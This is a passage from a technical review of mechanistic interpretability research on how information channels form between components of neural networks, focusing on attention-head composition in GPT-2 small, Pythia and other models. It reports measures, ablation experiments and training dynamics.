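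The constraint doesn't keep the streams distinct, though. Suppose two streams each take 10% of their new content from the other at every layer. The difference between them shrinks by a fifth per layer, leaving only about 1% after 20 layers. To preserve a message in one stream over a long distance, the model has to learn to keep the mixing weak or write the message again in later layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares these streams to an associative memory, in which each layer stores its output in a shared state. Later layers read from the blend and have no separate record of each earlier output.

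### When the designer cuts links

Designers can also remove links. AlexNet, an early example, splits its first two layers into two branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. These branches came to specialise in colour and texture.

*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that this division reappears when AlexNet is retrained, when other networks have a similar split, and when the training images come from a different collection. The same features are grouped together each time, so the division is not due to chance, although which processor handles colour may vary.

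Stronger cases of related features gathering in one branch appear in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose layers mostly have four branches. In one layer, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contained all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be about (1/8)⁹, or less than one in a hundred million. In the next layer, a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons contained all 30 features related to curves. These branches also take input from larger patches of the image than the others, which might favour certain features. But the two layers are similar in scale and content, so patch size alone doesn't explain why colour features gather in the first layer's branch and curve features in the second's.

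Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the later part of a branch can easily build complex curve features from simpler ones in the early part, and training then favours more curve features in the early part. If so, components that need to exchange a lot of information would end up where connections are dense, leaving less information to send between branches.

The same grouping may exist without any branches. Voss and colleagues examined the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which don't branch. The main pattern in these weights separated colour from black and white, and the second appeared to separate fine from coarse detail. The data seem to determine which features need to exchange information, and the missing connections between branches then determine which branch each group forms in. The researchers didn't measure how many dimensions the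 branches use to communicate after they rejoin, so their results show specialisation but not the size of the channels.

Residual networks may have hidden branches of their own, because every block adds its output to the same sum and blocks can therefore work partly in parallel. In very deep residual networks, Voss and colleagues typically see blocks specialise, perhaps because their exact order matters little there. This fits Veit and colleagues' finding that swapping blocks in a trained network increases the error only gradually.

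### Few links and costly links

In a network with few links, the length of the routes depends on where the links go. Suppose each layer is a row of 1,024 neurons, and each neuron takes input from three neurons in the layer below. If those three are its nearest neighbours, a signal needs 1,023 layers to get from one end of the row to the other. If the links are well scattered, a neuron can draw on all 1,024 inputs after seven layers, since 3⁷ is 2,187. Convolutional networks are Bushnaq's exception because their links are local, not simply because they have few of them.

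On a computer, a link between two distant neurons costs no more than one between neighbours, whereas a brain has to grow and maintain a longer fibre. A designer can imitate this by placing the neurons in an imaginary space and adding a penalty to the loss for each link, proportional to its length and strength. In a simple model, let b be the strength that a link would have without the penalty. Training then minimises

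½(b − w)² + λd|w|,

where w is the strength of the link, d its length and λ the price per unit of length. For a positive b, the best strength is b − λd, or zero if the price is higher than b.

With λ = 0.05, a link with b = 0.4 keeps a strength of 0.3 over a distance of 2. Over a distance of 10, the penalty is 0.5 and the link disappears. Only dependencies with b above 0.5 get a link of that length. The penalty therefore makes long channels scarce by design, whatever the untrained network was like. It also makes them harder to interpret, because a missing channel may mean either that the environment has no such dependence or that the dependence was too weak to exceed the penalty.

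If the penalty is on the square of a link's strength, as in ordinary weight decay, the first small amount of strength adds almost nothing to it. Every link that is at all useful therefore survives in a weakened form, and the network keeps many weak long links where the other penalty would have left a few strong ones.

A penalty on each link's length times its strength can favor one direct link over a long chain of relays. Suppose a signal must cross a distance of 10 and arrive at half its original strength. One direct link needs a strength of 0.5, so its penalty is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Ten links of length 1 each need a strength of about 0.93, because their strengths multiply, and their total penalty is 9.3. The chain adds less penalty than the direct link only if other signals already require most of its links.

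## How narrow are the channels found between distant attention heads?

A transformer's architecture only loosely limits the width of its channels. A head in GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, but it could use all 64 to communicate with a later head. Finding out how many it does use requires measuring trained models.

Most of these measurements concern indirect object identification, the two-name task that Adhikari simplified for tiny transformers. In the ordinary English version, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to Merullo and colleagues, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) had already worked out which heads in GPT-2 small perform the task and how they interact. Researchers could therefore test a method for finding channels on heads that were known to interact.

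### Queries, keys and values

A head's weights combine into two matrices. The OV matrix determines what the head moves by turning the stream at the attended position into the vector the head adds at its own position. The QK matrix determines where the head attends by scoring each pair of positions. Both matrices are 768 by 768 but have a rank of at most 64.

An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the position the later head attends from, which changes the later head's query. In key composition, it writes at a position the later head might attend to, which changes how well that position's key matches the query. A previous-token head does this for an induction head. In value composition, it writes at a position the later head attends to, and the later head moves that information to its own position.

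GPT-2 small's route for the two names uses value composition and then query composition. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) detects repeated tokens. At the second "John", it attends to the first and writes a signal that the name is a repeat. At the end of the sentence, head 7.9 attends to the second "John" and copies the signal to that position through its values. Its output then enters the query of head 9.9, a mover head, which copies whichever name it attends to into the prediction. The signal lowers 9.9's attention to "John", so the head copies "Mary". Heads like 7.9 are called inhibition heads, and GPT-2 small has three others, 7.3, 8.6 and 8.10.

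Five layers lie between 3.0 and 9.9, but the longest single step, from 3.0 to 7.9, crosses only three.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to measure from the weights alone how strongly one head's output feeds into another. Let W₁ be the earlier head's OV matrix and W₂ the matrix through which the later head reads, which is QK for query composition and OV for value composition. The composition score is

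‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In an example stream with two dimensions, the writer is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, so it writes strongly along the first direction and weakly along the second. Its norm is √10, or about 3.16. A reader that picks up only the second direction is a diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1, and its norm is 1. The product of the two matrices also has a norm of 1, so the score is 1/3.16, or about 0.32. For a reader that picks up only the first direction, the product has a norm of 3 and the score is about 0.95.

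The low score is misleading because the second reader receives everything the writer puts in its direction. The writer's stronger output along the other direction dominates the norm, which lowers the score. If we score the writer's two parts separately with this reader, the weak part scores 1 and the strong part scores 0.

A channel can have little effect on the whole-matrix score. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong parts, and one direction that the first head writes exactly matches one that the second reads, while all the others overlap by chance. The whole-matrix score is then only about 8% higher than for two unrelated heads, but the score for the matching part alone is about 3.5 times that of the other parts.

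### One part of a head at a time

This is roughly what Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random heads. They therefore applied the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W = s₀ U₀V₀ᵀ + s₁ U₁V₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃ U₆₃V₆₃ᵀ.

Each part reads along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength s, and writes it along another. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Their read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are their write directions.

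The known partners now stood out. Part 2 of head 8.6 (8.6.2) scored five standard deviations above the average part of that head when paired with mover head 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant part. At the earlier step of the route, two parts of head 3.0 scored far above its other parts when paired with part 6 of head 7.9. When the researchers ran the model on long sequences of random tokens, the two corresponding directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. The signal from 3.0 to 7.9 therefore uses mainly two dimensions, and the signal from each inhibition head to 9.9 uses mainly one.

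The researchers tested whether the model depends on these parts by deleting them one at a time and measuring the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally cut this score by 7 to 14%, but removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

A small drop could mean that the other inhibition heads make up for the loss, or that the same head also sends the signal along other directions. A second experiment helps separate these explanations. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring part of every inhibition head and deleted the other 63 parts of each, the average inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so one direction per head preserves a little under half of the effect. Keeping the strongest part of each head instead left a score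 of only 0.04, so the matching direction matters far more than the size of the output. The main part of the channel is close to one-dimensional, but some of the signal takes other directions.

### What the single direction carries

The researchers then replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a chosen point on its line. They used 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with it second. Moving the point one way along head 8.10's line made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The number on the line is therefore a pointer to a place in the sentence, and the names themselves don't have to pass through the channel. Neither random heads nor other parts of the inhibition heads gave the same control.

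Interventions on a few directions can be misleading, so the researchers also swapped the contents of the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked the model's final output. On average, the swap removed 97.5% of the preference for the correct name, but it reversed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. A single direction that other researchers had optimised directly for this task removed 111.5% of the preference, which means the model favoured the wrong name on average, and reversed 45.1% of the answers. The inhibition channel performs nearly as well, although the researchers derived it from the weights.

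Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in a second model, Pythia-160M, where one inhibition head communicates mainly through a single part. Adding the fully trained part to copies of the model saved earlier in training strengthened their inhibition.

### When a narrow channel gets crowded

A channel needs little capacity to indicate one of two names. To test more choices, Merullo and colleagues built a task in which a prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

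Moving along one inhibition direction was no longer enough to select every object, because 9.9 attended mostly to the first or last and rarely singled out those in between. The researchers then varied three directions at once, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and recorded where 9.9 attended at about 9,000 points in the resulting space. The space divided into wedges, one for each place in the list, and new wedges appeared as the list grew. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

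The researchers next set the three numbers to values in the region for the correct object. With 3 objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With 8, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with 4. The gain often exceeded 20 percentage points.

These figures suggest two separate limits. With 3 objects, the regions are still large, yet the unmodified model is wrong about a third of the time. Choosing a better point fixes many of these errors, so the model seems to have enough room but set the pointer badly. With 8 objects, accuracy is only about 51% even when the researchers set the pointer, which suggests that the channel itself has too few distinguishable places. The intervention uses the position of the right answer, so it measures what the channel can convey. The model would still have to work out the answer to benefit.

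Even one direction can carry a finely graded number, so this limit depends on how precisely the writing heads set the three numbers and how finely head 9.9 distinguishes them. Widening the channel and checking whether longer lists became easier would test this directly. Larger models do handle longer lists better. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version performs well up to about 10 objects, but the researchers did not check whether larger models use wider channels or a different mechanism.

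### No outlier for keys

The method found nothing comparable for key composition. When Merullo and colleagues tested it on previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, which are also in Kevin Wang and colleagues' map, no part stood out.

Other evidence suggests that such channels exist but use several directions. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) describes a shared low-rank subspace, a "bridge", that connects previous-token heads to induction heads. Removing this subspace from the attention calculation sharply reduced copying accuracy, while keeping only this subspace had the opposite effect. Swapping QK matrices between induction heads did not significantly reduce the predicted probabilities, so these heads seem to read from much the same directions. A method that looks for one outstanding part would miss a signal spread fairly evenly over several. Induction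 heads may need more directions because they have to match one token among thousands, while an inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid.

### Measuring the overlap of whole subspaces

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) fix the whole-matrix score differently. They ignore the strength of each direction and measure only how much the space one head writes to overlaps with the space another reads from.

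They first find the direction in each space that lies closest to the other space and measure the angle between the two. They then repeat this among directions at right angles to those already chosen, until they have 64 angles. The Projection Kernel is

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

The overlap is 64 if the two spaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Random spaces in GPT-2 small overlap by about 5.3. In the two-dimensional example, ignoring strength replaces the writer's strengths of 3 and 1 with 1 and 1, so both readers get a composition score of about 0.71 instead of 0.95 and 0.32.

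To compare the two measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues used each one to rank all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. They then checked how well the top pairs in each ranking identified the 36 of 144 heads that have a role in the indirect-object task or a closely related one. They summarised precision and recall in a single number, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking because a quarter of the heads have such a role.

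| Model | Projection Kernel | Composition score | Composition score from two weight matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

The whole-matrix composition score is barely better than chance on GPT-2 small, which agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding. The score in the last column uses only the weights with which one head writes and the other reads. This simpler score recovers over half of the Projection Kernel's advantage in BLOOM and Qwen, so ignoring the strengths accounts for only part of the improvement. The comparison does not include Merullo and colleagues' part-by-part scores. Two general measures of matrix similarity did better than the Projection Kernel for value composition in GPT-2 small.

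The measure that adds up overlap in all directions gives some of its highest scores to links from inhibition head 8.10 to several mover heads, and from previous-token heads, including 4.11, to induction heads. It therefore detects key composition that a search for one outstanding part missed. But even the top 30 links of each kind omit some known ones, including those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head.

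The choice of measure also affects how long the channels appear to be. The composition score often gives high ranks to pairs many layers apart, such as heads in layers 1 and 11, while the Projection Kernel's top links for this task mostly connect heads in later layers. Across all pairs, the two measures agree closely, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs that score highly on at least one measure lowers the correlation by itself, but the two lists of strongest links clearly differ.

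A high Projection Kernel score does not mean that a channel is narrow, because a score of 8 could come from eight perfectly shared directions or from 64 that each overlap weakly. The measure's most useful result may be identifying head 4.7, which nobody had looked for. This head overlaps unusually strongly with what earlier heads write and with what later heads read. When Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model, they found that 4.7 attends mostly from each token to itself, so it may relay information within each token's stream. The stream carries information forward anyway, so they could not tell how much 4.7 adds.

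### Signals on particular inputs

Scores based on weights describe potential channels. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, measured the traffic by splitting a head's attention score on an actual sentence. If the reading head has the stream vector x at its own position and y at another, its score for that pair is

s₀(x·u₀)(v₀·y) + s₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + … + s₆₃(x·u₆₃)(v₆₃·y),

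where the u and v are the directions from the QK matrix.

Franco and Crovella treated the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and counted the rest as signal. If the terms were 10, 4, 1, −1, −2 and −3, the last five would add up to −1, so only the 10 would count as signal. The rule can therefore exclude a direction with a real positive effect when negative terms cancel it. They suspect that it instead keeps too many directions.

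Over 256 sentences, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. Its width depended on the head's function. The previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one direction, and inhibition head 8.6 used about six. Head 3.0 used a broad set, as we'd expect, because checking whether two tokens are the same requires comparing them in full. Yet the signal it sends to head 7.9 occupies only about two dimensions, so a narrow channel may carry the result of a comparison that needed much more information.

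To check that these signals mattered, Franco and Crovella removed them from the output of the writing heads. Almost every removal they tested made the model worse at the task, and adding the signal a second time made it better. These changes typically altered the length of the stream vector by less than 1%.

Training seems to create this pattern. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, found that one to four directions typically accounted for the attention of the heads they studied. In Pythia, attention came to depend on only a few directions as training progressed. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated a trained head's directions but kept the strengths the same, so it doesn't come from a few large strengths. This may be because, for a matrix of fixed size, the highest attention score for a given pair of vectors comes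 from a single part whose two directions match them. Training that rewards attention to one pairing would then tend to build one such part.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defines the search for a channel precisely. Given a head that attends to some token, the task is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace. The subspaces found this way were again small. The accompanying poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, also reports signals that direct a head's attention to an attention sink, a token the head attends to when it is inactive. Some narrow channels may therefore control when a head is active rather than carry facts about the text.

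Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the method by testing each combination of an earlier component and a direction separately. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the average map shrank from 639 links to 154, and most signals used a single direction. The refined method also works on models that rotate queries and keys according to position, for which Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key scores, and it traced Gemma-2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

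The method probably makes channels look narrower than they are. It removes the most influential signals first and stops when the head's attention falls below a threshold. If ten directions contribute and removing the top two is enough to break the attention, the map shows only two. The count is a good estimate of how few directions must be removed to break the attention, but only a lower limit on how many carry information.

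A head can use one or two directions on each occasion and still use many of its 64 over the whole range of text, because the signals vary with context. When the correct name comes second in the sentence, the signals into head 9.9 fit the description "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, head 9.9 receives a markedly different signal about sentence structure. In a multilingual model, the same heads exchanged partly different signals in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The descriptions of these signals are tentative because a language model wrote and judged them. By the researchers' test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance, compared with 31% in Gemma.

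### How researchers chose the pairs

Nearly all these results start from heads already known to affect a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find such heads by disabling or replacing them and checking whether the model's answer changes, which works best when a few heads have large effects. A channel that spreads its information over many heads and directions would be much harder to notice, so the known pairs are probably biased towards strong, simple signals.

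The task also favours narrow channels, because one number is enough to choose between two names. It doesn't require a long route either, since the two heads in Adhikari's one-layer model solve the simplified version by addition. One head raises both names, and the other raises the correct name and lowers the wrong one. Adhikari suggests that large models use more complicated circuits because they have to perform many tasks at once. If so, GPT-2's training on general text shaped the route from 3.0 to 9.9, and we can't learn what each of its channels is for from one task.

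Testing a new measure against the same list of heads doesn't remove the bias. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison, a strong link between two heads outside the list counts as a mistake, even if the heads do communicate. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may detect kinds of communication that the list doesn't cover.

Franco and Crovella repeated their count on 256 passages unrelated to the task and again found that attention depended on few directions, though they included only cases where more than half of a head's attention went to one token. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition.

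Merullo and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from weights to behaviour. They searched all earlier heads for parts that matched head 9.9 and found the strongest match in head 8.3, which had no known role in copying. Head 8.3 attended to plausible continuations. After "I am eating", it gave an earlier mention of food about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% for a noun that didn't fit the verb. But when they boosted the matching signal, 9.9's attention to the same word rose inconsistently, and only from 9% to 12% on average. This was the one strong match they chose without knowing its function, and its effect was much less certain than those of the channels they already knew to look for.

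## How common are long channels across a whole transformer?

We can't learn how common channels are from a survey that starts with heads already known to work together. Wang instead scored every possible writer against every possible reader in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, without choosing a behaviour in advance. The scores cover heads, neurons, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. GPT-2 small has about 633 million writer-reader pairs, and Pythia-6.9B has about 134 billion.

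### What counts as chance

The score C is the composition score, extended to any component that reads from or writes to the stream. Its square is a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = the sum over k and l of pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ.

Here qₗ is the share of the writer's squared strength in its l-th output direction, pₖ is the share of the reader's squared strength in its k-th input direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions.

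Wang's baseline is the average C² when the writer keeps its strengths but points in random directions. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and a full set of d perpendicular directions add up to 1. Under a random rotation they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The weights in the formula also add up to 1, so C² averages exactly 1/d, whatever the strengths are. In GPT-2 small, that is 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

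The strengths do affect how far the score varies around this average. A writer that used all 768 directions equally would score exactly 1/768 after any rotation, whereas the score for two neurons, which have one direction each, varies a lot. Wang worked out the exact standard deviation for each pair of heads and called a pair super-coupled if its C² was at least two standard deviations above chance, and avoidant if it was at least two below. Random weights put 2 to 3% of pairs in each group. In trained models, the shares were much larger:

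| Model | Keys: above / below chance | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In each of the seven models, 70 to 89% of head pairs were far from chance, averaged over keys, queries and values. For values, avoidance was more common than coupling in every model, but Wang does not settle why.

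These shares measure how confidently we can rule out chance, not how strong the coupling is. Heads 4.7 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small score 15.7 standard deviations above chance, which is typical of super-coupled pairs there. If the two heads were completely perpendicular, they would score 36 standard deviations below chance, so their C² is about 1 + 15.7/36 = 1.44 times the chance level, and C is about 0.043 instead of 0.036. If each head's 64 parts were equally strong, this increase could come from three exactly shared directions or from a slight tilt spread over all 64. Similarly, an avoidant pair 8 standard deviations below chance has a C² only about 22% lower than a random pair's, so its heads still overlap.

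By contrast, few pairs of neurons are strongly aligned. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron, and most overlap about as much as random directions do. But 140,927 pairs have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance. Only 2,066 pairs, or about one in 300,000, reach 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, about one pair in 72 million does. On ordinary text, the activations of the strongly aligned pairs in GPT-2 small had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The aligned neurons may communicate, but two neurons can also vary together because both respond to the same input.

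So strong direct links are rare between neurons, while weak alignment is widespread between heads. Part of this contrast comes from how alignment is measured. A head's score averages over many directions, which makes a small systematic shift easy to detect. A neuron pair can't count as avoidant, because even a score of zero is only 0.7 standard deviations below chance.

### Which links stand out

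In GPT-2 small, 47% of the candidate links between heads are super-coupled. To select only the exceptional ones, Wang compared each link's score with the median for links of the same kind (key, query or value) spanning the same number of layers. Wang set the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the selected links should be false. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates (3.7%), which join 717 of the 9,504 pairs of heads.

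The 3.7% covers only links that are strong relative to the rest, so it is not an estimate of how common channels are. The method assumes that real links are scarce and takes the middle of the distribution as the background. If most heads communicated moderately well, that level would become the background, and the method would select only the pairs that exceeded it. The count also depends on how we measure the background's spread. Using an ordinary mean and standard deviation, which the strongest links inflate, would remove 61% of the selected links.

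The selected links seem to favour long distances. They cross a median of five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs. Links connect 6.4% of pairs in adjacent layers and 12.5% of pairs 11 layers apart. Wang concludes that communication in the model is long-range.

However, the threshold changes with distance. As an invented example, suppose key scores centre on 0.045 with a spread of 0.004 for adjacent layers, and on 0.034 with a spread of 0.002 for layers ten apart. A threshold of three spreads above the centre is then 0.057 for neighbours and 0.040 for distant pairs, so a distant pair that scores 0.041 gets a link but a neighbouring pair that scores 0.055 doesn't. A higher rate at long range therefore means that a larger share of distant pairs stand out from other pairs at the same distance, which doesn't imply stronger coupling there.

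The comparison with random rotations uses the same baseline at every distance, and it shows more local coupling. Heads in layers 2 to 6 mostly couple with heads in the next one to three layers, and heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to couple with one another less than the baseline. The main exception is layer 0, the first layer, whose heads couple less than the baseline with heads in layers 1 to 7 but strongly with those in layers 10 and 11 and with the output matrix.

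This exception may explain much of the high rate of channels at long range, which could reflect what the first layers do rather than distance itself. All 144 pairs that are 11 layers apart join layer 0 to layer 11, and every pair ten layers apart has its writer in layer 0 or 1.

An even longer connection starts at the initial token vectors, before layer 0. Heads and neurons in every layer align with these vectors more than chance predicts, and for neurons the alignment grows with depth. The share of neurons with above-chance alignment exceeds the share with below-chance alignment by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 in layer 11. The last neurons before the output therefore seem well suited to detect the original token's identity.

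These channels span many layers, but every direct link in the census covers a short internal distance. We therefore can't use the census to determine how often training builds a channel that needs many components to relay a message.

### Removing a group of linked heads

To test whether the links are related to the heads' behaviour, Wang used an algorithm that sorts heads into groups with many links inside them and few between them. It divided 133 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five groups, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, even though the algorithm used only the model's weights.

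The copying test uses a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. GPT-2 small's loss is 12.40 nats lower on the second block than on the first. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the probability of the correct token. Wang froze heads by replacing each head's output with its average, so that it no longer depended on the input, and measured how much of the improvement on the second block disappeared.

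| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Copying lost |
|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

Freezing 30 random heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%, so the group contains much more of the copying mechanism than its size would suggest. Head 4.11 writes more strongly than any other head into the keys of all five induction heads, yet freezing it alone has little effect. Freezing it together with the other 24 has a far larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. The group therefore contains backups. A strong link in the weights can be dispensable because other heads do the same job when it is missing, so competition during training doesn't always leave a single route.

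The results are mixed in other models. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the five main induction heads removed only 4.7% of copying, while freezing their 47-head group removed 93.4% and freezing random sets of the same size removed about 2%. In Pythia-2.8B, the group held 443 of the 1,024 heads, so it is weak evidence about precise boundaries. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the group removed 97.1%, nearly as much as freezing the group itself, and Wang treats that model as a caveat, not as evidence.

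These experiments remove whole heads, so they don't test the links between them. Thirty heads could all contribute to copying and use similar directions without sending much to one another. Removing only the shared directions from a writer's output, as Merullo and colleagues did for the inhibition heads, would test the links.

Weak links may also matter collectively. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how well they align with the inputs of the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed less than 1% of copying, but freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. A map of only the strong links would leave out most of this influence.

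### When alignment and avoidance appear

The saved copies of Pythia let us follow the scores over time. In Pythia-160M, the shares above and below chance developed as follows:

| Training step | Keys: above / below | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
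| 16,000 | 58% / 22% | 71% / 15% | 25% / 56% |
| 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |

Most heads' keys and queries align with earlier heads within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. Avoidance in keys and queries appears only between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and continues to grow. In values, 7% of pairs already avoid each other at step 1,000.

Pythia-2.8B follows the same order, and later training undoes some of its early alignment. At step 1,000, 79% of key pairs and 84% of query pairs were above chance, and none were below. By the end of training, the shares above chance had fallen to 55% and 52%. For values, coupling fell from 56% to 27% of pairs, while avoidance rose from zero to 50%.

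### Crowded house or scattered trappers?

This history looks like Wentworth's crowded house, since almost everything aligns early and separation comes later. If each channel needed considerable pressure to form, we would not expect most pairs of heads to have one after 1,000 steps.

But his argument takes the untrained network as the default, and there each pair overlaps by about the amount expected by chance. Training produces both the alignment and the avoidance. At most, the early alignment shows that channels between heads are easy to form during training.

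Long channels may take few adjustments to form because they share directions instead of being separate. Suppose 12 writers and 12 readers all align with one direction in the stream that is useful to all of them. Only 24 components have changed, but all 144 pairs now score above chance. The number of aligned pairs grows with the product of the numbers of writers and readers, while the number of adjustments grows only with their sum. The directions that represent the current token could have this effect, since components in every layer read them. The random-rotation baseline can't distinguish this from 144 pairs that each have their own direction.

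Training might select for avoidance between two heads because the output of one interferes with the work of the other. But avoidance may also be a side effect of the heads doing different jobs, for example if the later head reads the identity of the input tokens while the earlier one writes evidence about the next token.

Most importantly, the scores identify potential channels but don't measure how much signal they carry, which also depends on the size of the writer's output. A writer with a typical output of size 10 and an overlap of 0.036 with a reader changes what the reader receives by 0.36. A writer with a typical output of size 1 and an overlap of 0.3 changes it by only 0.3, even though its score is much higher.

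To settle how common long channels are, researchers would have to perturb each component slightly on ordinary text and measure the effect on every later component, before and after training. MadHatter's Jacobian calculation did this on a small scale for an untrained GPT-2, but only for tokens two positions apart. Until someone makes the comparison over long distances, the early spread of alignment is only weak evidence that long channels are common.

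### Two directions that copying needs

If many heads share the same directions, we can look for those directions instead of counting pairs. For each direction in the stream, Wang added up its squared coupling with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, and with the matrices at the start and end of the model. Directions that many components use have the highest totals.

In GPT-2 small, the totals decline smoothly, with no sharp drop after the first few. In the test that Wentworth proposed to MadHatter, a slow decline like this would point to many overlapping channels instead of a few main ones. However, these totals were calculated from the model's weights, not from measured effects.

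Copying depends on position, since a previous-token head has to find the token one place back. Wang therefore took the ten directions with the highest totals and chose the two that relate most to a token's position and least to its identity. Pythia models have no position vectors in the stream, so Wang estimated their position signal from activations on random tokens. Wang then deleted the two chosen directions from the stream at the input of every layer and before the final prediction. The next table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the activations vary most.

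| Model | Chosen pair: copying lost | Chosen pair: rise in text loss | Most variable pair: copying lost | Most variable pair: rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats | 87.4% | 7.0 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

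Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by at most 0.2 nats. The chosen directions clearly matter, but for much more than copying. Even the smallest increase from deleting them, 1.3 nats, cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a quarter of its original value. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so an increase of 8 to 10 nats destroys almost all of the model's ability to predict text.

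The effect is more specific to copying in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the first block of random tokens rose only from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, while the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.25 to 11.89, so the model lost most of the benefit of the repeat. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss on the first block rose by about 4 nats, so the model was damaged more generally as well as losing its ability to copy.

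The deletion shows that copying depends on these two directions, but it may depend on many others too. The two may also serve as a common reference instead of carrying messages. If they encode each token's position for the heads, deleting them could stop copying even though the copied content travels in other directions. A very narrow shared signal could then support many channels.

### A subspace for tasks learned from examples

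How much space a shared signal takes up may depend on how many tasks use it. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 34 kinds of factual relation, such as country to capital, in the language model Llama-3-8B. Each prompt gave 12 examples of a relation and then asked about a new item. In a corrupted version, the examples no longer followed a consistent rule.

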